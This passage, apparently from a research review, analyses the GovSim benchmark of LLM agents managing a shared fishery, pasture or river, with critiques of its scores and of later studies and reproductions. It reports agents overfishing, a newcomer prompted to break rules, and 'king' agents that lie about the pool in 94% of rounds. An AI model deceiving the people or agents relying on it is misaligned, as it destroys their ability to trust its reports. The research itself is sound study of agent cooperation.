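If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run lasts twelve months. The agents make their first catch before they can talk to each other, so they can cause a collapse before they have a chance to agree on a limit.

If $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of month $t$, the most that the group can catch without shrinking it is

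$$f(t) = \max\{x : 2\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\},$$

or half the stock. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

The instructions tell each agent that a ton of fish earns $1,000 and that its goal is to optimise its long-term income over many months. They do not mention when the run ends, so the agents have no known last round in which to defect. Piatti and colleagues tried to word the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

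Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds graze their flocks on 100 hectares of common pasture. In the other, factory owners share a river, and every pallet of widgets they produce pollutes 1% of its water.

### Six scores for one run

Survival time is the last month that begins with a living stock,

$$m = \max\{t : h(t) > 5\},$$

and the survival rate is the share of runs with $m = 12$. An agent's gain $R_i$ is everything it catches during the run, and the published figure is the average over the five agents.

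Efficiency compares the group's total catch with 600 tons, which is what it would get from 50 tons a month for twelve months:

$$u = 1 - \frac{\max\left(0,\; 600 - \sum_i R_i\right)}{600}.$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2 \cdot 5 \cdot \sum_i R_i}.$$

Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit:

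$$o = \frac{\text{number of catches above the limit}}{5m}.$$

Five hypothetical groups show how these scores can disagree:

| Group | Survival time | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 tons every month | 12 | 120 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone takes 6 tons every month | 12 | 72 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone takes 10 tons for eleven months, then 20 | 12 | 130 | 100% | 100% | 8.3% |
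| Everyone takes 20 tons in month one | 1 | 20 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| One agent takes all 100 tons in month one | 1 | 20 | 16.7% | 20% | 20% |

A group that catches all the fish immediately still scores 16.7% on efficiency, because it catches 100 of the possible 600 tons. This is the lowest score a group can get by overfishing, so scores just above it also indicate failure.

Efficiency equals the gain divided by 120 unless the group catches more than 600 tons, so the two scores rank groups in the same order up to that point. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a later study that uses GovSim, reports the other five scores but not efficiency.

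The third group empties the lake in month twelve but should still count as a survivor. In the published results, a group that empties the lake in month one has a survival time of 1, not 0, so a month counts if there were fish in the lake before that month's catch. By the same rule, a group that empties the lake in month twelve has a survival time of 12. The survival rate shows whether the resource lasted to month twelve, but not whether any of it was left afterward.

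The over-usage column assumes a limit for each agent of one fifth of the group's threshold, or 10 tons when the lake is full. Taken literally, the published formula compares each agent's catch with the whole group's threshold, which is 50 tons for a full lake. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiments, and its results fit only the lower limit. When five copies of GPT-4o mini took 20 tons each, over-usage was 100%. In groups of three GPT-4o mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, it was exactly 60%, or three agents in five.

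### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. The table gives the averages over all 15 runs, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them:

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time | Gain per agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 ± 2.2 | 66.0 ± 14.6 | 55.0% ± 12.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 ± 2.9 | 58.5 ± 22.1 | 48.8% ± 18.4 |
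| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 ± 2.6 | 62.4 ± 22.0 | 52.0% ± 18.3 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 ± 2.3 | 36.3 ± 12.0 | 30.3% ± 10.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 ± 1.5 | 31.5 ± 5.8 | 26.2% ± 4.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 16.7% ± 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 16.7% ± 0.0 |

Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month of nearly every run, and no model sustained it in all 15 runs. Piatti, Jin and colleagues summarise the results more harshly in *GovSim*, the page that accompanies their code, reporting cooperation in only 2 of 45 combinations of model and scenario. Those are presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the fishery, the only two combinations in which the resource survived all five runs.

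Claude 3 Opus has a higher survival rate than GPT-4-turbo and a lower gain, but neither difference exceeds the noise. The resource survived in seven runs with Claude 3 Opus and six with GPT-4-turbo. Their average gains differ by 3.9 tons, and each average has a margin of about 22 tons. GPT-4o's lead is also uncertain, because the resource survived in eight of its 15 runs, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 79% if the runs were independent. The data clearly separate the top three models from those whose resource collapsed immediately, but not from one another.

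The overall averages also combine very different results from the three scenarios:

| Model | Fishery: survival rate, gain | Pasture: survival rate, gain | Pollution: survival rate, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 71.4 | 20%, 57.9 | 40%, 68.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100%, 108.8 | 0%, 23.1 | 20%, 55.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60%, 56.3 | 80%, 99.2 | 0%, 20.0 |

Claude 3 Opus sustained the pasture in four of five runs, while GPT-4-turbo's pasture collapsed in month two of every run. In the fishery, GPT-4-turbo never failed and Opus failed twice. The three scenarios are mathematically identical, so the story used to present them apparently had a large effect on how the models played. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the other scenarios require agents to relate two, such as sheep and grass. This explanation fits the average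 results but not those of Opus, which did best in the pasture.

One disagreement between metrics is larger than the noise. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived every run, but GPT-4-turbo's agents each caught 37 tons more, with a standard deviation of about 8 tons for each model's catch.

### Equal survival and unequal catches

The 2025 reproduction shows the same contrast more sharply. Curvo and colleagues ran each model three times in the fishery:

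| Model | Survival time | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 120.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 71.3 | 59.4% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 23.0 | 19.2% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 24.7 | 20.6% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 20.0 | 16.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

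GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo score equally on survival, but their efficiencies differ by 40 percentage points, with almost no variation between runs. GPT-4o's agents caught too little, averaging 5.9 tons each per month, or about 30 for the group. That leaves 70 tons in a full lake, which would double to 140, but the lake holds only 100, so the excess growth is lost. The group could have caught 50 tons and the lake would still have refilled to 100 tons by the next month.

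The instructions may have contributed to this caution. In their worked example, five fishermen catch 30 tons in total, or 6 each, and GPT-4o's average is very close to that. Some groups also settled on lower limits through discussion. In one conversation from the original study, the agents had caught 49 tons, just within the limit. One worried that this was too close to the limit, and another proposed a collective limit of 40 tons. A group that kept to 40 would score 80% on efficiency.

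GPT-4o mini, by contrast, has perfect equality because all five agents took 20 tons each, which emptied the lake in the first month. In the original study, Llama 2 70B did the same in every fishery run. Equality measures how evenly the agents divided the catch, however small or destructive it was, so it is informative only alongside survival or gain.

Over-usage has a different flaw because it counts excessive catches without measuring their size. A catch of 100 tons counts the same as a catch of 11. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, has the lowest over-usage of any model whose fish stock collapsed, yet its groups rarely got past the first month. Its scores are consistent with one of the five agents taking nearly all the fish, which would destroy the stock but add only one catch to the count.

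Some of the gains in the reproduction are impossible under the rules. If a group empties a lake of 100 tons in the first month, its five agents average 20 tons each. Curvo and colleagues nevertheless report these averages for models that always collapsed in month one:

- 32.7 for Llama 2 13B
- 30.0 for Llama 2 7B
- 29.3 for GPT-3.5
- 27.3 for Mistral 7B
- 26.3 for Qwen2.5-7B

They do not explain the excess. For the four models other than GPT-3.5, the averages and deviations match three runs in which two averaged 20 tons and the third averaged between 39 and 58. For GPT-3.5, all three runs must have averaged more than 20 tons. One possible cause is that the program sometimes recorded what agents requested instead of what they received. For example, five requests for 50 tons would produce the outlier needed to explain Llama 2 7B's average. Whatever the cause, the error puts Llama 2 13B ahead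 of Llama 3 8B on gain and efficiency, although Llama 3 8B's fishery lasted a month longer.

The choice of score also affects what the reproduction shows about language. Curvo and colleagues translated the instructions into Japanese to test whether a language associated with a more collectivist culture would make agents more cooperative, and found no significant difference in behaviour. The survival times support this finding, since DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months, GPT-4o eleven and GPT-4o mini one. But DeepSeek-V3's efficiency fell from 99.5% to 71.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 59.4% to 72.8%. With so few runs, these shifts may be chance, but they are too large to support the conclusion that language made no difference.

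### Removing the discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion to test its effect on the four models with survival rates above 10%. They conclude that communication is critical for cooperation, because over-usage was 22 percentage points higher without it. The evidence from the other scores is much weaker. Equality fell by a statistically significant 4 points, but the drops of one month in average survival time and 4 tons in average gain were not significant.

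Without discussion, survival time rose in five of the twelve combinations of model and scenario, fell in five and stayed at twelve months in two. It fell most for Claude 3 Opus in the pasture, from 10.2 months to 2.3, and for GPT-4o in the pollution scenario, from 9.2 to 2.4. In the fishery, it did not fall for any model. GPT-4o survived every fishery run with and without discussion, even though its over-usage rose from 0.4% to 31.7% when discussion was removed. An agent can exceed its fifth of the limit without harming the lake if the others take less.

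Part of the increase in over-usage may come from the way it was calculated. A run that ends after one month has only five catches, so over-usage has to be a multiple of 20%. The original study reports 35.71%, or 5/14, for Claude 3 Haiku in every such run. Other one-month results equal 2, 3 or 4 fourteenths, and some averages can be matched only if a few runs used 13 or 12 as the divisor. The divisor is too large and varies from run to run, so it could include messages as well as catches. If so, removing the discussion would shrink the divisor and raise over-usage even if every agent caught the same amount. Including messages would also explain why Llama 3 70B's over-usage in the fishery is 39.4% in the original study and 100% in the reproduction, although the fishery collapsed early in both.

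Piatti and colleagues also had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' messages into categories. One of the researchers checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with 72% of the labels. The paper gives the average share of negotiation messages as 54% in one place and 62% in another. Punishment and excuses together made up about 1% of messages. The agents in Welfare Diplomacy also rarely punished anyone. In GovSim, agents cannot fine or exclude an overfisher and can only criticize it or overfish in return.

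### A newcomer and groups of different models

Piatti and colleagues also tested how a group handles a member who behaves differently. Four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, and then a fifth joins that has not seen the earlier months. Its instructions are to make money, to take risks and break rules if necessary, and not to care whether any fish are left.

The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, survival time from 9.3 months to 6.6 and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. The drop in survival came entirely from the pasture and pollution scenarios, where no run lasted twelve months, while every fishery run still did. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in month four, then took less after the others discussed the problem.

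The effect on gain is less clear. Piatti and colleagues report a fall from 66.0 tons to 34.8. In the fishery, they compare the newcomer groups' 81.0 tons with 108.8, but the second figure is GPT-4-turbo's result in the standard test. GPT-4o's was 71.4, so its groups caught slightly more with the newcomer than without, though the difference is well within the noise. In the other two scenarios, the reported gains are about 12 tons per agent. That is too low to be an average over five agents, because they must take at least 19 tons each to exhaust the stock.

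This test measures the damage to the group, unlike the exploiter test in Welfare Diplomacy. The four original agents also received new instructions to care about their village, so the test does not isolate the effect of greed.

Curvo and colleagues mixed models instead of instructions. They put GPT-4o mini, which always collapsed on its own, with models that always survived on their own:

| Group | Survival rate | Survival time | Gain per agent | Over-usage |
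|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o mini | 100% | 12.0 | 95.9 | 6.1% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o mini | 0% | 3.7 | 32.3 | 68.9% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o mini | 33% | 6.3 | 43.1 | 40.0% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o mini | 0% | 1.0 | 24.0 | 60.0% |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o mini | 0% | 1.3 | 23.6 | 83.3% |

GPT-4o mini typically took 20 tons in the first month, then cut its catch to a sustainable amount once the others had proposed a limit. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can guide weak ones. Results from the groups with DeepSeek-V3 support this, provided that enough fish remain after the first catch for discussion to help.

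The second row is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. In self-play, GPT-4-turbo did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 on every score where they differed. With one GPT-4o mini agent added, the lake collapsed within about four months for GPT-4-turbo but lasted the whole year for DeepSeek-V3. The over-usage figure is above 20%, the most that one agent in five can account for, so GPT-4o mini was not the only agent overfishing.

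A plausible explanation is that the group agreed on 10 tons each and did not lower the limit when the stock shrank. Ten tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. If all five then keep to 10 tons, 30 remain and grow to 60, then 10 remain and grow to 20, and in month four the lake is empty. In one DeepSeek-V3 group, by contrast, the total catch fell to 46 tons in month two, with one agent taking only 6. This difference between the two models could not appear in self-play, because neither let the stock fall far enough to need a new limit.

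### Selfishness or poor forecasting

The payoffs make selfishness a doubtful explanation for why a group empties the lake. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each in the first month. If the fifth takes the remaining 60, it earns nothing after that. If all five instead take 10 tons every month, the fifth earns 120 tons by the end of the year. A selfish but patient agent with cooperative neighbours would therefore preserve the lake. Piatti and colleagues also note that even a purely selfish agent has to weigh what it takes now against what it can take later.

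Overfishing by a small amount, however, is a true social dilemma, because each agent would gain by doing it but all of them would lose if everyone did. If the fifth agent takes 15 tons while the others take 10 each, 45 remain and grow to 90. The group must then limit itself to 40 tons, or 8 each, to refill the lake. Over the two months, the overfisher gets 23 tons instead of 20, and each of the others gets 18.

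Agents might also empty the lake because they expect the others to do so, and holding back would then mostly leave more fish for the rest. They make the first catch without discussion, so they can't rule this out. An agent that emptied the lake in month one may therefore have been selfish and impatient, failed to foresee the collapse, or distrusted the others.

The agents' explanations do not settle whether they overfish because of poor forecasting or self-interest. In one mixed group, a GPT-4o mini agent said that catching 20 tons was a good balance between a large catch and leaving enough fish for everyone. That is a forecasting error, because five catches of that size leave no fish. In another group, an agent running the same model said the extra fish might help it get ahead.

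Piatti and colleagues tested forecasting directly with four kinds of question, each with 150 variations per scenario. They then measured how well each model's accuracy predicted its average survival time, using $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the accuracy accounts for:

| Task | $R^2$ with survival time |
|---|---|
| Work out next month's stock if everyone takes a given amount | 0.69 |
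| Choose a catch without talking to anyone | 0.92 |
| Find the largest sustainable catch, assuming equal catches | 0.76 |
| Find the largest sustainable catch, with no such assumption | 0.82 |

The second task is the best predictor, but it involves almost the same decision agents face in month one, when most failing groups collapsed. Its $R^2$ therefore mostly shows that models make similar choices in similar situations. The other three tasks test reasoning more directly. Their results suggest that models that reason better about the resource make it last longer, though stronger models probably also differ from weaker ones in other ways.

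Some models could not reliably calculate the sustainable limit, and others could but still exceeded it. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku found the sustainable catch in only 9% of the questions that assumed equal catches. Llama 3 70B answered all of those questions correctly but chose a sustainable catch in only 4% of cases, and it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. In the pollution scenario, Claude 3 Opus scored 100% on the calculation but made a sustainable choice in only 10% of cases, and every run collapsed in the first month. Inability to calculate cannot explain the Llama and Opus results. Either these models did not do the calculation when choosing, or they did it and did not use the result.

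A one-sentence hint helps distinguish these possibilities. It is based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The sentence specifies the amount, evidently 10 units per agent at full stock, but contains no instruction to take less. The payoffs stay the same.

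On average, survival time rose by four months, gain by 29 tons and efficiency by 24 percentage points, leaving out two combinations that already had the maximum survival time. Survival times in months, before and after, varied considerably:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
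| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |

Llama 3 70B could already calculate the limit, yet telling it the limit raised its survival time in the fishery from one month to twelve. This suggests that it had not been using the calculation when it chose how much to catch, since an agent that had worked out the limit and disregarded it would have no reason to change its behaviour when told it again. The same hint changed nothing in the pasture, and the model's failure there remains unexplained.

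Survival alone doesn't show the full improvement from the hint. GPT-4o already survived every fishery run without it, but its gain rose from 71.4 tons to 117.2 with it. In the reproduction, GPT-4o mini went from immediate collapse to a perfect score on every metric, which requires all five agents to take exactly 10 tons every month. The agents may have understood why the limit mattered or just copied the number.

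In *Reproducibility Study*, another replication, Silverio and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of social reasoning and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. They also found that a model with only 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, could sustain the resource. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, report that models trained to reason do better than general-purpose models of similar size, and that newer models depend less on explicit limits than older ones do. The high survival times with the universalization prompt are therefore weak evidence of moral reasoning.

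Curvo and colleagues also reversed the scenario. Five housemates have to spend time taking out trash, and the house becomes unlivable if too much builds up. The rules mirror those of the fishery. A selfish agent should leave the work to the others, so a group of selfish agents should fail here too. Yet eight of the eleven models tested kept the house livable for twelve months in every run, whereas only three had sustained the lake that long in every run. The eight included GPT-4o mini, which had emptied the lake in every run.

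Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to achieve an equal gain. They also noticed agents discussing a rota, which never came up in the fishery and probably reflects how people write about household chores. A simpler explanation for the difference is that some models tend to choose large amounts. This habit would look greedy in the fishery, where it destroys the lake, but public-spirited in the trash scenario, where it keeps the house clean.

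Together, the hint and the trash scenario make simple selfishness an unlikely explanation for most of the early collapses. They do not show that the agents were willing to make sacrifices, because restraint in GovSim also serves an agent's own long-term income. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses tasks in which helping others neither benefits nor harms the helper, to separate willingness from self-interest.

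## Later versions of GovSim: who survives and who caused the collapse

GovSim's main scores measure the state of the shared resource. But a lake can last while the people who fish it starve, and if it collapses, the scores don't show whose fishing emptied it. Both problems are easy to miss under the original rules, because agents need no minimum catch and all have the same powers. Four studies from 2026 changed the rules, the scores or both.

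### Survival with and without starvation

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, adds hunger and law-making to the fishery. Each of five agents needs 7 tons per round. A shortfall comes out of the agent's savings, and an agent that cannot cover it starves and leaves the game for good. There are three levels of scarcity:

- **Abundance:** The lake holds 100 tons throughout. It can yield 50 tons per round, and the group needs 35.
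- **Duress:** The lake's capacity shrinks to 65 tons. Over twelve rounds the sustainable catch just matches the group's needs, so the agents have to save the early surplus.
- **Fatal scarcity:** The capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which yields 28 per round, enough for only four agents.

In half of the main conditions, agents can also make laws. After each harvest, they hold a discussion and can propose laws written as short Python programs. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, and the proposal takes effect if a majority votes for it. Laws can cap catches, move savings, fine overfishers or expel members. Rehm ran eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each model ran five times in every condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition.

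If $m$ is the number of completed rounds out of $T = 12$, $R$ the number of agents that starved and $A_T$ the number left at the end, the two main indicators are

$$\text{intact-community survival} = \mathbf{1}[m = T \text{ and } R = 0], \qquad \text{continuity} = \mathbf{1}[m = T \text{ and } A_T \ge 1].$$

A run therefore counts as intact if it reaches the end without starvation, while continuity requires only one remaining agent.

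| | Intact, no laws | Intact, laws | Continuity, no laws | Continuity, laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| **Duress** | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| **Fatal scarcity** | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Under abundance, laws raised intact-community survival by 22.5 percentage points but continuity by only 12.5, which was not significant. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. Under fatal scarcity, laws raised intact survival by only one run in 40. Continuity rose from eight runs to ten, but the total number of surviving agents was 18 both with and without laws.

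The choice of indicator matters most for Mistral Large 3. In the abundant lake without laws, its groups reached the last round in all five runs and never took more than the sustainable catch. They tied for first on continuity, and the original GovSim would have given them perfect survival scores. But they tied for last on intact-community survival, at 0%, because on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive at the end. The groups caught about 353 tons over the whole game, less than the 420 that five agents need, so agents starved even though the lake stayed healthy.

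A community can count as intact even after expelling members. The one run with laws that counted as intact under fatal scarcity had passed a law expelling four of its five members, including the law's author. Rehm also tried two changes that each raised intact survival under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, or 11 runs in 40. When the models could reason at length, all 11 successful runs involved expulsions, and fewer than three members were left on average. When the group started with a treasury of 100 tons, ten of the 11 surviving communities kept all five members. The two changes score the same on intact-community survival, though a count of survivors would distinguish them.

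Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. In the main runs with laws, 16.9% of proposals had a preview that named someone to be expelled, and voters approved 1.6% of these. In a controlled replay of one such law, approval was 8.3% when the preview named the victim and 54.7% when the expulsion would take effect only in a later round, so survival under scarcity depends partly on what the ballot shows.

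### Who overused the resource

Rehm dropped GovSim's over-usage score because at most 1.08% of catches exceeded the whole-group limit in its published formula. Rehm replaced the score with the share of rounds in which the group's total catch exceeds half of the lake's capacity. This measures how often the group overfished, but not who was responsible.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, goes the other way and scores each role separately. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 that doubles after each of twelve rounds, up to the same limit, and collapses if less than $12 remains. They cannot talk. If agent $i$ takes $z_i$ and the four together leave $P_{\text{left}}$, the agent earns

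$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P_{\text{left}}}{4}.$$

In the game between equals, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the boss game, the cap is the same, but one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In a fourth version, the king first tells the three peasants the size of the pool and may lie about it. Averaged over eleven models, the survival rate falls from 95% among equals to 65% with a boss, 27% with a king and 13% with a king who can lie.

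Borah counts a move as over-usage if it exceeds an equal share of the sustainable total, which is $15 when the pool is full. If the others leave $q_t$ in the pool in round $t$ and the leader then takes $\ell_t$, the leader extraction rate is the average of the leader's share over the $m$ rounds played:

$$\text{leader extraction rate} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{q_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{q_2} + \dots + \frac{\ell_m}{q_m}\right).$$

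In the king game, five of the models compare as follows. The last column averages over-usage over all four agents:

| Model | Rounds survived | Leader extraction rate | Over-usage, king | Over-usage, peasants | Over-usage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.0 | 15.2% | 8.3% | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 29.7% | 63.3% | 0.6% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 40.0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
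| o4-mini | 1.2 | 90.0% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Gemini's pool lasted the whole game because the king held back while every peasant took too much. Gemma's peasants kept to their shares, but their king then emptied the pool in round one. The overall figure still makes Gemini's group look three times as bad as Gemma's.

The leader extraction rate can also mislead on its own. o4-mini's 90% rate makes the king seem to have caused the collapse, but the king took only about $29 in the first round. The peasants must already have taken roughly $90, well over the sustainable $60.

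Llama's figures are the same in all five runs and fit one sequence of moves. In round one, the peasants take $15 each and the king takes $60 of the remaining $75. The last $15 doubles to $30. In round two, the peasants take $9 each, the king takes nothing, and the pool collapses. The king's rates of 80% and 0% average 40%, and each role overuses the pool in one of the two rounds. Counting dollars taken above the fair share would show more clearly who caused the collapse, with $45 for the king and about $5 for each peasant.

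GPT-5's boss had an extraction rate of 37%, almost the same as Llama's king, and exceeded its share in every round. Yet the pool survived every run because the workers took only about $9 each, which left enough for the boss's $30. A high extraction rate may therefore mean either that a leader destroys the resource or only that it benefits from the others taking less.

Borah reports a correlation of −0.86 between leader extraction and survival time across the eleven models and concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. Some of that correlation is built in, because a king who takes everything ends the game at once, and the average extraction is then based on that round alone.

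Lying mainly changed how payoffs were distributed. In six models that Borah analysed together, kings announced a false figure in 94% of rounds. Survival time did not fall significantly (from 4.5 rounds to 3.8), but the leader extraction rate rose by 9 percentage points and payoffs became less equal. However, four of those six models had already failed every run with an honest king, so their survival could hardly get worse. Gemini, which was not among the six, survived every run with an honest king but collapsed in round three when the king lied.

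Efficiency, a score that Borah carried over from GovSim, fits the new payoffs poorly. It rewards a group for taking the full sustainable amount, but under these payoffs the group earns the most by taking nothing. Every $3 that an agent takes earns it $1 and costs the four agents together $3 in shared returns. In the game between equals, GPT-4o had the highest total payoff of the eleven models, $1,052, but ranked ninth on efficiency.

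### One weighted score

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* merges five GovSim scores into one. It rescales each to run from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and combines them as

$$S = \frac{2 \times \text{survival time} + 2 \times \text{survival rate} + 2 \times \text{low over-usage} + \text{gain} + \text{equality}}{8}.$$

The results below express $S$ on a scale of 0 to 100. The study gives agents statements about their relations with one another, for example that John and Kate feel affection or hostility, and tests three kinds of relation (attitude, trust and influence) on four models. In groups of three, entirely positive relations scored higher than entirely negative ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the confidence interval excluded zero in ten. But in groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with positive relations as with no statement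 about relations, so friendly prompts don't necessarily improve on ordinary ones.

The study publishes only the merged score for each condition, so outsiders can test other weights only indirectly. For GPT-4.1, the gap between positive and negative relations was 81 to 82 points. Survival time, survival rate and over-usage carry 25 points each, so a gap above 75 requires improvement in all three, and shifting weight among them could not reverse the order. For Qwen-3-32B, the gaps were +25 for attitude and −21 for influence, both uncertain. A change in one component could produce either gap, so different weights might well reverse them.

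Swapping the weights of equality and over-usage is enough to reverse the ranking of two groups that both empty a full lake in the first month. With the original weights, a group whose five agents take 20 tons each scores 16.7 points. A group in which one agent takes all 100 tons scores 26.7, because over-usage counts only one excessive catch. With the weights swapped, the first group scores 29.2 and the second 19.2.

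Rehm's results allow a test on real runs. The table applies the formula to the abundant lake without laws, with continuity as the survival rate, efficiency as the gain and Rehm's group measure in place of over-usage:

| Model | Published weights | Equal weights | Intact-community survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.3 | 94.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.7 | 94.1 | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 92.3 | 87.6 | 0% |
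| Qwen 3.5 122B | 89.9 | 89.7 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 82.4 | 81.2 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0 | 27.7 | 0% |

Weighting the five components equally swaps first place with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth. The gaps are small and each model has only five runs, so the swaps mean little. A more serious problem is that none of the components measures starvation, so Mistral Large 3 ranks third or fourth even though most of its agents starved.

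### Survival without discussion

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removes GovSim's monthly discussion, so the five agents see the stock and everyone's past catches but have to coordinate without communicating. The study compares seven ways of prompting a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, over 50 games per scenario. In its proposed method, also called Theory of Scene, each agent infers from the shared situation whether the group should converge on a target, divide it or take turns, and then takes the role that its label (A0 to A4) implies.

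Both scores differ from the originals. "Survival" is the average number of rounds that the resource lasts, as a percentage of twelve, and total gain adds up the catches of all five agents. For four of the methods, they were:

| Prompting method | Fishery: survival, gain | Pasture: survival, gain | Pollution: survival, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Scene | 99.0%, 550 | 72.0%, 254 | 84.5%, 397 |
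| CFD (rejects choices based on arbitrary conventions) | 84.2%, 525 | 49.7%, 257 | 43.7%, 244 |
| HypMinds (tests guesses about the others' strategies) | 80.7%, 448 | 35.8%, 189 | 23.0%, 147 |
| ReAct (plain step-by-step reasoning) | 46.5%, 226 | 21.3%, 129 | 11.7%, 109 |

In the pasture, Theory of Scene and CFD have similar total gains but very different survival times. CFD's groups took about 43 units per round for six rounds, and Theory of Scene's took about 29 for almost nine. Gain alone hides this difference, partly because it includes everything a group takes in the round when it exhausts the resource. Theory of Scene's collapses also happened in single rounds, when agents that had correctly divided the sustainable half of the resource by five for many rounds divided the whole resource instead.

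Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting the others' behaviour backfires, because an agent that expects heavy harvesting has a reason to harvest first. The results are mixed evidence that such distrust causes early collapse. The predictive method ProAgent averaged 16.4% survival, below ReAct's 26.5%, but HypMinds, another predictive method, averaged 46.5%.

The safest comparisons are between prompting methods within the study, since the model and the rules stay the same. Some figures also convert to GovSim's original units. Dividing Theory of Scene's gain in the fishery by five gives 110 tons per agent, close to the 108.8 that GPT-4-turbo reached in 2024, although Theory of Scene used a different model, a special prompt and no discussion. Survival percentages convert to months, so 99.0% is 11.9 months, but they do not convert to survival rates. Theory of Scene's average of 85.2% therefore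 cannot be compared with GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% in the original study. For example, ProAgent's groups exhausted the resource in the first round of all 50 pollution games, which gives a survival score of 8.3% but a survival rate of zero.

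## The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia contest: individual scores in settings that reward cooperation

The Concordia contest scored agents individually, whereas GovSim scores a whole group, usually copies of a single model. The contest placed each agent among players it had never met and used the agent's own return to measure how well it cooperates. This measure is valid only if an agent cannot do well without cooperating, which depends on how the organisers designed the scenarios.

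The contest was part of the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Smith and colleagues published the results a year later.

### Twenty-five agents built on one model

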